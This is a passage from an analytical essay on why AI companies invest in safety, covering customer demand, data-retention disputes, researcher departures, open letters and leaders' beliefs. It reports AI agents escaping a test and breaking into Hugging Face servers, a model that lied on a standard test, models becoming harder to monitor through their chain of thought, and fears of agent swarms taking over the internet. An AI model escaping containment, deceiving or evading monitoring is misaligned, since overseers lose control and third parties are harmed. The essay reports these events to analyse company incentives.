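Anthropic also lists the certificate among the ways it meets its voluntary commitments, including those from the Seoul summit. In an overview of these commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic noted that their core requirements overlap considerably. A company can therefore show the same work to both officials and customers, which makes the certificate weak evidence that either group motivated the work.

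Many buyers also question their suppliers, mostly about data. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by Convective, a consultancy that helps firms adopt AI, describes a typical check. The compliance team asks whether the supplier keeps the firm's data, someone finds the words "zero data retention" on the supplier's website, and nobody checks further. Convective points out that the phrase covers several separate promises, each with its own conditions. It sells advice on such matters, so it has a reason to make buyers sound careless. But if firms are this casual about their own data, they are unlikely to look closely at a supplier's tests for biological weapons risks.

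Contracts give buyers more leverage, but buyers may use it for purposes other than safety. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use of its models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases, or to ask for extra contractual protections. Those customers would presumably want protection against losing a tool they rely on. Anthropic's refusal to loosen its restrictions made it look like a riskier supplier.

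Comparing companies gives the prediction little support. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, yet its safety framework got the lowest of SaferAI's twelve scores. Mistral, which also relies heavily on business customers, came last in the AI Safety Index. Both have less catastrophic risk to manage than the leading companies, but their customers evidently buy from them without insisting on a detailed plan for catastrophes. OpenAI, which has a very large consumer business, scored within a point of Anthropic.

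### Why firms choose a supplier

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". Fortune found Anthropic's commercial success somewhat ironic, since its founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it focused too much on commercial products.

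In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp provides corporate cards, and its data cover only spending by its own customers, who may not be typical.

Figures prepared for investors deserve more caution, because people who own or sell shares in an AI company benefit if everyone believes it is winning. PitchBook, for example, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 on a quality score and OpenAI 4.8 in a report about what Anthropic's shares might be worth. Even a perfect count of customers wouldn't explain why they chose one supplier over another.

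It is hard to tell how much business customers demand safety itself, because many of the qualities they want make a model both safer and more capable. An agent that follows instructions accurately, for example, is less dangerous and gets more work done. Sometimes safety and usefulness conflict. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Claude often declined to answer questions, which reduced both its errors and its usefulness. A law firm might pay for that caution, but a marketing department might find it frustrating.

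Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was fast but slower than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's recent models, the quality of OpenAI's Astra, and unpopular data storage rules that came with Anthropic's newest model. Seasonal habits may also have contributed. If Mowshowitz was right, customers were responding mainly to how well the models worked, and the data storage rules, the only safety measure among these causes, put them off.

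Price also matters a great deal. A consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, called the risk of firms switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a firm willing to switch to one to save money is probably not paying its current supplier to protect strangers from misuse.

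Analysts still list trust among buyers' concerns. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* names it alongside costs, and predicts that both will conflict with investors' demand for profit once Anthropic goes public. But a buyer can trust a supplier to protect its data and keep the service running without having any view on how the supplier handles catastrophic risk.

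### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

On the cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its status as a public benefit corporation as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". The company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

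A company might write this sentence to attract investors who think a careful company will last longer. It might also write it to warn investors that the directors may put other things ahead of profit, which investors are entitled to know.

After reading the relevant parts of Anthropic's IPO filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing includes little about the risks to people other than investors. This is partly because a prospectus exists to inform investors.

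Mowshowitz's reading is more telling. If Anthropic thought costly safety work brought in enough business to pay for itself, it would have good reason to tell investors. Playing down its willingness to bear those costs suggests it expected investors to see them as money lost. Anthropic might also have had legal reasons not to boast in the filing.

### The dispute over stored prompts

The unpopular rules on storing data are the best test of this motive, because they helped protect the public but disadvantaged customers. Some businesses had agreements that Anthropic would not store their prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026, Anthropic overrode those agreements for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. To use them, customers had to let Anthropic store their prompts and the answers for 30 days.

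Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only when a company looks at many requests together. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless on its own. The individual requests in a larger espionage or extortion campaign may look harmless too.

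The policy included protections for customers. Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using tools that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days, except in rare cases such as a safety investigation.

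Even so, a bank that agreed to this took on a new risk of leaks and more work for its compliance staff, while much of the benefit went to potential victims elsewhere. In Tsoy's terms, the safeguard raised clients' costs when it was supposed to lower them. A company that cared only about pleasing buyers would probably not have imposed it. Anthropic argued that monitoring also helps customers, because criminals sometimes steal their login details and misuse their accounts. But customers who wanted that protection could have asked for it, and many had specifically contracted for the opposite.

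OpenAI took advantage of the opening. On August 19 it announced zero data retention for its own frontier models, in an offer aimed at organisations that handle sensitive material such as health and financial records, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*, reported. With it came a new monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) explained how it works:

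1. The prompts stay on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer controls the key.
2. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across related requests.
3. If it finds one, OpenAI receives a narrow signal about the type of activity, and its staff don't see the text.
4. The customer can investigate with its own records and may choose to share them with OpenAI.

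OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that the most serious misuse may not show up in a single exchange, but they disagreed over who should hold the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia thought the design was feasible but said an alert would be difficult to verify.

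This arrangement should work well when a thief has taken over a customer's account, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It looks weaker when the customer misuses the model. OpenAI would still get the alert and could presumably close the account, but it would have less information. Buyers have little reason to mind this weakness, since it endangers other people, not them.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to relax its rule by letting businesses keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud systems, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026). The old rule had stopped some firms from using the models at all. Popular AI stressed that the mandatory copy would still exist and only its location would change.

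Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) confirmed the change on September 1. The company had worked on it with more than 100 customers, in industries such as banking, healthcare and law, and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That much consultation takes time, so customers' complaints probably prompted the change, and OpenAI's offer probably added urgency. On November 23, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that businesses could now keep their prompts and the answers on their own servers.

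In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of the models covered by the rule, without having any data stored. In June it had presented storage as part of deploying these models responsibly, but by September it was willing to do without it for many weeks before the replacement was ready, so that those customers could start using the models. It presumably still screened individual requests, and it may have offered the exemption only to firms it considered low-risk. But customers had clearly pushed it into accepting less monitoring than it had wanted.

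The wish for revenue doesn't explain why Anthropic imposed a safeguard that its customers disliked. But Anthropic then suspended the safeguard for a time and redesigned it under pressure from those customers, which shows how much revenue matters even to the company with the best safety grades. The redesigned version may catch misuse nearly as well and protect privacy better, in which case the pressure did no lasting harm.

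### Refusals and reduced performance

Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that the new Fable was a response to customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". The company estimated that typical work would cost 25% less than before.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected customers, with safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Refusals are most likely to block legitimate customers in these fields, because a researcher looking for holes in a bank's defences asks much the same questions as an attacker. Misuse could also do the most damage in these fields. Checking customers lets Anthropic sell to the researcher without loosening the safeguards for everyone, as long as the checks work.

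Delays are harder to soften in this way. A business can't use a model that its supplier is still testing, and another supplier may already sell a similar one. Most buyers would notice only the wait if testing took two more months, even though the extra tests might greatly benefit the public.

Anthropic has also deliberately reduced Fable 5's performance for a few customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card in June 2026 that it uses controls to make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. These controls affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and the system doesn't tell users when it applies them.

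Buyers who value reliability wouldn't ask for a product that secretly gets worse at certain tasks, so customer demand can't explain the controls. Anthropic's concern about the pace of AI development might explain them, but the organisations they are most likely to affect are those trying to build a rival model, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason not to help competitors.

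## Recruiting and keeping researchers

An AI company's researchers know far more than its customers about how it tests its models. Some took the job partly because they worry about what AI could do, and a company may invest in safety to attract and keep such people even if its leaders think the danger is exaggerated.

A leader who fears a catastrophe would want the safety work done even if nobody on the staff cared about it, but one who only wants to keep researchers will give them what they value, which may not be what lowers the risk most. Researchers might prefer computing time and the freedom to publish over delaying a model they have spent a year building.

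The motive works only if these researchers are hard to replace, can tell whether the safety work is real, will leave or protest if it isn't, and have somewhere better to go. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their own careers, which fit the first and last conditions. Before OpenAI hired them, Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. Few people have this kind of experience, and companies, governments and non-profits all want to hire them.

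### Lower pay for work people value

Economists have measured what people will give up for a job they believe in. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked whether companies that let their researchers do and publish science can pay them less. Comparing salaries across companies could give the wrong answer, because the companies most open to science may also hire the best scientists, who command higher salaries everywhere.

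Stern avoided this problem by surveying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. If the same biologist is offered $100,000 by a company that allows publication and $115,000 by one that doesn't, the gap can't come from a difference in ability. Stern found that jobs with more involvement in science did tend to pay less. They could instead have paid more, because a company that takes part in science may learn of discoveries sooner and share the profits with its staff.

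*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports randomised experiments on two online marketplaces for short-term work. Workers named the pay they would accept, some of them after reading about the employer's social responsibility. In the first experiment, the message lowered the pay workers asked for only slightly on average. But the best performers, who would otherwise have asked for more than everyone else, asked for no more than the others after reading it. In the second experiment, workers who read the message asked for 44% less for the same job than those who didn't.

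These were brief online jobs, so the 44% is weak evidence of what an AI researcher would sacrifice. The workers may also have had selfish reasons, since research from Columbia Business School suggests that people expect a responsible employer to treat them better. They also had only the employer's word that it was responsible. Applicants to an AI company must likewise rely mostly on what it tells them, but someone who has worked there for two years has seen how it behaves. Companies that want to recruit researchers should therefore have a reason to make safety efforts that outsiders can see, and those efforts should also need to convince employees if the companies want to keep them.

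A company with only this motive would spend up to

N × (q × H + d)

a year on safety, where N is the number of its researchers who care, q is how much the spending lowers each one's chance of leaving that year, H is the cost of replacing one, and d is the pay each forgoes to work somewhere careful. Suppose a company has 200 such researchers, each would cost $20 million to replace, and each accepts $300,000 less. If safety work cuts their chance of leaving from 15% to 10%, it is worth $260 million a year to the company. That would fund a large safety team. It wouldn't justify a delay that costs $2 billion in sales.

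If companies invest in safety to recruit and keep researchers, we would expect them to make concessions after researchers leave. We would also expect them to do more safety work that the public can't see than a concern for reputation alone would produce, since their staff can see it. Companies whose researchers joined mainly for reasons other than safety should do less of both.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

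In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would work on how to control AI smarter than people. The promise was partly a recruiting advertisement, and OpenAI didn't keep it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI was "long overdue" in taking the implications of its work seriously. He joined Anthropic later that month.

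All four conditions held here. The team could see that it hadn't received the computing power. Its leaders were hard to replace, and they left, one of them straight to a rival. OpenAI broke up the superalignment team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Then, according to VentureBeat, it announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors, and said it had begun training its next frontier model. The committee was a concession of sorts, though it cost much less than a fifth of the company's computing power would have.

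A week later, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Until that May, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had also put former staff at risk of losing shares they already owned. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy.

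After the departures and the letter, OpenAI made inexpensive changes to its procedures but did not visibly increase the resources that Leike had asked for. Press coverage may explain the changes just as well as the fear of losing more staff.

### The bidding of 2025

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior hires could get anything like that. Several prominent OpenAI researchers joined Meta within weeks. Anthropic refused to match such offers for individual employees and still lost fewer people than its rivals, according to Dario Amodei, its chief executive, who had an obvious interest in saying so.

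Retention figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, give his claim some support. In a report published just before Meta's spree, the firm estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. SignalFire uses its database of employees to advertise its help with hiring, so it benefits from publishing striking numbers about talent, though the ranking may be accurate.

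The figures fit the idea that companies that are careful about safety keep their staff, but Google DeepMind's retention was almost as high as Anthropic's despite clearly lower safety grades. Anthropic was also small, fast-growing and increasingly valuable, and each of these makes people want to stay.

Meta is the natural test of whether companies put less effort into safety when their researchers joined for other reasons. Its low grades fit that idea, but researchers who join for the money may still care about the risks. Shengjia Zhao moved to Meta from OpenAI, and a year later, as Meta's chief scientist, he was one of more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed a statement on slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Meta's score in the AI Safety Index also rose by a quarter in the year after the hiring spree. The new researchers may have asked for more safety work, though no one has shown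 that they did.

### Open letters

Staff can also put pressure on a company without leaving. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter urging their leaders to refuse the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune reported that the total later reached nearly 900. The Decoder reported that more than 100 people who worked on AI at Google separately asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits.

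OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. By then staff had protested, and the company had lost at least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work. But customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, so OpenAI's change of position can't be attributed to staff pressure alone.

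In April, Google agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter of protest when news of the deal leaked, and the number later grew to around a thousand. Google did not change its position and told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

A similar protest had worked in 2018. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened the staff's position, and that Google had made it harder to organise by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google's leading competitors, except Anthropic, had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, so an unhappy researcher had few places to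 go.

Some of the objectors did leave, but Google kept the contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside, including by lobbying Dean, before giving up. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned that October over Google's military contracts.

These protests were about how a customer would use the models, so they are better evidence of how much power staff have than of why companies test for catastrophic risks. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, was closer to that subject. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development if the world needs to.

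| Letter | Signatories | Request | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 13, mostly from OpenAI | Freedom to warn about risks | OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy |
| February 2026 | Nearly 900 at Google and OpenAI | Refuse two military uses | OpenAI signed a deal, then promised to renegotiate parts; Google signed later |
| April 2026 | About 1,000 at Google | Drop the Pentagon deal | Google kept the deal |
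| July 2026 | 1,171 across the industry | Government help in preparing to slow down | OpenAI endorsed the aim |

The number of signatures seems to have mattered less than how much signatories asked of the companies. The July letter did not yet ask the companies themselves to do anything. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, so it was hardly a revolt against management. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and wrote that companies should start designing ways to slow down voluntarily before the government gets involved.

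### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) summarises what Jacob Coxon told the Wall Street Journal about leaving Anthropic, which he announced on September 8, 2026. He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model. He still thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

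Coxon was blunter on X, where he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) described a flood of messages inside Anthropic after his announcement.

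Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was one of the people who agreed. He replied that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low.

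Coxon's case is good evidence that a reputation for safety attracts researchers, including those who build models and don't work on safety. But he left Anthropic within a year. He objected to the race itself and didn't accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work, so more of that work might not have changed his mind. Dropping out of the race would cost Anthropic far more than any researcher is worth to it commercially.

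He also left the AI industry altogether. A company has less to fear from this than from losing a researcher to a more careful rival, because no competitor gains when a researcher leaves the industry.

Anthropic signed the Joint Commitment at the White House that autumn, three weeks after Coxon resigned, but this is weak evidence that departures produce concessions. xAI, Meta and the other signatories accepted the same terms, and his resignation can't explain why they did. All of them probably signed because models had broken into other organisations' systems.

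### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the end of that month OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the most serious of those incidents, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

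The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1, and OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, set out the explanations that each researcher gave a week later:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
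- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and its IT department had failed to remove it when she asked.
- Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor.

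In their joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues added that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also denied leaking information to the press about a model that would be harder to monitor. They worried that colleagues would now be afraid to speak up and that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

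OpenAI rejected this, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and it didn't connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. But it never published the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge whether the punishment fitted them. There may be confidential facts that would make OpenAI look better, and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss them.

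A company anxious to keep its safety researchers would probably still have handled this differently. It could have given written reasons, or told everyone else what the rules on talking to outsiders now were. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules. Real misconduct would explain why OpenAI wanted the three gone, but not why it left their colleagues uncertain, unless it thought that few would leave or wasn't much worried if they did. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter.

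Their letter is also some of the best evidence that the hidden effort exists. Korbak had been investigating why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Wang had helped lead a programme of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had discussed monitoring commitments with directors and senior executives. A company concerned only with its public image would have little reason to fund this work, but a company that feared accidents, or whose leaders feared a catastrophe, would also fund it.

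### What happens after the critics leave

Resignations over safety can make a company more careful because it fears losing more researchers, but they can also make it less careful because the people who leave are usually the ones who pressed for safety. In the made-up example above, safety work was worth $260 million a year to a company with 200 researchers who cared about it. If 80 of them left and the company replaced them with people who didn't care, the same work would be worth only $156 million a year. The company could then cut back on safety and lose the next most worried group, and so on.

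The effect of a critic's public resignation depends on recruitment. If it puts off future applicants, critics become harder to replace. If the company can find equally good people who don't mind, it may be glad to see critics leave. Hubinger and Coxon held similar views about the danger, but because Coxon has left, only Hubinger can still argue for caution in Anthropic's meetings or threaten to resign.

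Former employees can still have considerable influence on a company from outside. In April 2025, a group of them joined independent experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. The next month, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that its non-profit parent would stay in control. To the extent that the former employees succeeded, it was because the two attorneys general had the legal power to object, so their influence from outside was a form of regulatory threat.

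### Shares and automation

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares or options that vest, meaning that they belong to the employee only after a set period of work. Someone who resigns with $6 million in unvested shares loses all of it, or $18 million if the company has tripled in value. A researcher worried about safety may therefore stay for the money, without the company having to offer better safety work. This is another reason to be careful with retention figures, especially from a company as successful as Anthropic.

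Giving up equity can also make a resignation more convincing. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). That makes it hard to see his departure as a publicity stunt for the company, though it doesn't make him right about AI.

After a public listing, employees can more easily sell their vested shares, so some become rich enough to leave or to speak freely. But those who keep their shares have a new reason to dislike bad news and expensive delays, because both can lower the share price on the day they become public. Owning shares won't give Anthropic's researchers much of a say, since its founders keep most of the votes.

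Automation may matter more in the long run. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI agents can do most of a researcher's work, replacing that researcher costs less. If the replacement cost fell from $20 million to $5 million, the safety work in the example would be worth $110 million a year to the company, well under half as much as before. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking headcounts were already making it harder to organize the kind of protest that had ended Project Maven.

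For a while, AI agents could give some researchers more influence over their company rather than less. The few people who can direct hundreds of agents, or tell whether their results are sound, may be harder to replace than any researcher is now, so the company would have a strong reason to listen if one of them threatened to resign. But there would be fewer of them to notice if the company stopped doing the safety work that outsiders can't see.

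## Leaders' own beliefs about the risk

A leader who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe has a reason to pay for safety work even if it lowers profits and no customer, judge or employee would notice if it stopped. This belief makes a company safer only if the leader holds it sincerely, concludes that the company should be cautious rather than try to build powerful AI first, and has the power to act on that conclusion.

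Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and controls xAI, so if xAI is careless, the cause must be what he really believes about the risk or how he thinks he should act on those beliefs. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but answers to its parent company, Alphabet, so a careless release there would be weaker evidence about his beliefs.

### Why a worried leader might race

People who said they feared AI founded several of the companies that now build it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

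1. Others will build very powerful AI whatever we do.
2. We would build it more safely than whoever would lead without us.
3. From the front we can also make the others safer, because they copy our methods and governments listen to us.
4. Our joining won't speed up the race enough to cancel these gains.
5. So we should build it, and try to lead.

Whether this works depends on the size of the effects. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 15% if a careful one does. A careful company joins the race and has a 40% chance of leading it. The overall risk falls to 18% (0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 20%). But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds three percentage points, the risk ends up at 21% and the company should have stayed out. In symbols, joining helps only if

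q × (c − s) > a

where q is the company's chance of leading, c and s are the risks under a careless and a careful leader, and a is the risk that the extra haste adds. Influence over rivals can reverse the answer. If they copy enough safeguards to cut their own risk from 20% to 17%, the total is 19.2% even with the haste, and joining was right after all.

The premise that others will build AI anyway is convincing for any single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. The premise is less convincing for the companies together, since each can point to the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also points to authoritarian states, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about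 AI, isn't sure whether racing can be right even if others would build AI anyway. But he argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on the job must do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

Three AI companies were started by founders who thought they would be more careful than the company they were worried about. This history is discouraging because each new company added a competitor to the field. Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI as an alternative to OpenAI.

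There is some evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. Amodei also says that when a responsible practice leads new recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But if Anthropic weakens a promise, its rivals can copy that just as easily.

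Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. His claim is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without competition from Anthropic.

The argument also recommends what an ambitious founder who wasn't worried would want to do anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This overlap of motives doesn't refute the argument, but it means that building powerful AI quickly is no evidence for or against a sincere belief in the danger. What leaders said before they had anything to sell is more useful evidence, and so is what they give up when they can do so without losing their place in the race.

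### What leaders said before there was money in it

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December, so he wasn't advertising its products. Musk had called AI our biggest existential threat the year before. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

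These dates make it hard to argue that the companies invented the danger to make their products sound impressive. They are weaker evidence of what the leaders believe now. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or about whether government could reduce it. Commercial interest may also have influenced him, since OpenAI had grown much larger by then.

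Amodei has stayed alarmed for longer. Nolan reports that he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and in January 2026 he published a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a warning of civilisation-level damage. But he is less direct with some audiences. According to Soares, when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, he changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Mowshowitz found that Anthropic also plays down the danger in its prospectus, which suggests that the company does not see frightening people as good for business.

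In October 2026 Amodei publicly answered Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei listed things the company had done in the past year that were good for safety and bad for business. They included supporting California's transparency law SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular, putting unusually strict biological safeguards on its models, refusing to sell to companies based in China, delaying its Mythos model and defying the Pentagon.

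Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each item on the list. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agreed that the items had been expensive and didn't think any was a scheme, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced the company to act in several cases. The list is still hard to explain if nobody in charge is worried about the risk, because a company that only wanted good publicity could have got it for less money.

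Amodei has also changed his position in response to events, as someone who really believed in the risk would. In 2023, he thought pausing AI made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

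His proposed response was more cautious than the warning. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Limiting the pace of progress would require the other companies, and eventually other governments, to join in.

### Beliefs and grades

If leaders' beliefs drove safety effort, companies with worried leaders should get better grades. Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have leaders whose views are well known:

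| Company | What its leaders have said | Grade, Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | C |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that put AI among the risks of extinction | C |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017 | D+ |
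| xAI | Musk called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014 | F |
| Mistral | Its leaders consistently play down frontier risk | F |

Mistral fits the explanation well. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders had no strategy for controlling very advanced AI, and they would have little reason to spend heavily on preventing something they don't expect to happen.

xAI doesn't fit. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he announced xAI. Two years later the company released Grok 4 without a system card. The following month it published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a standard test. A week after that, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that lied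 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding.

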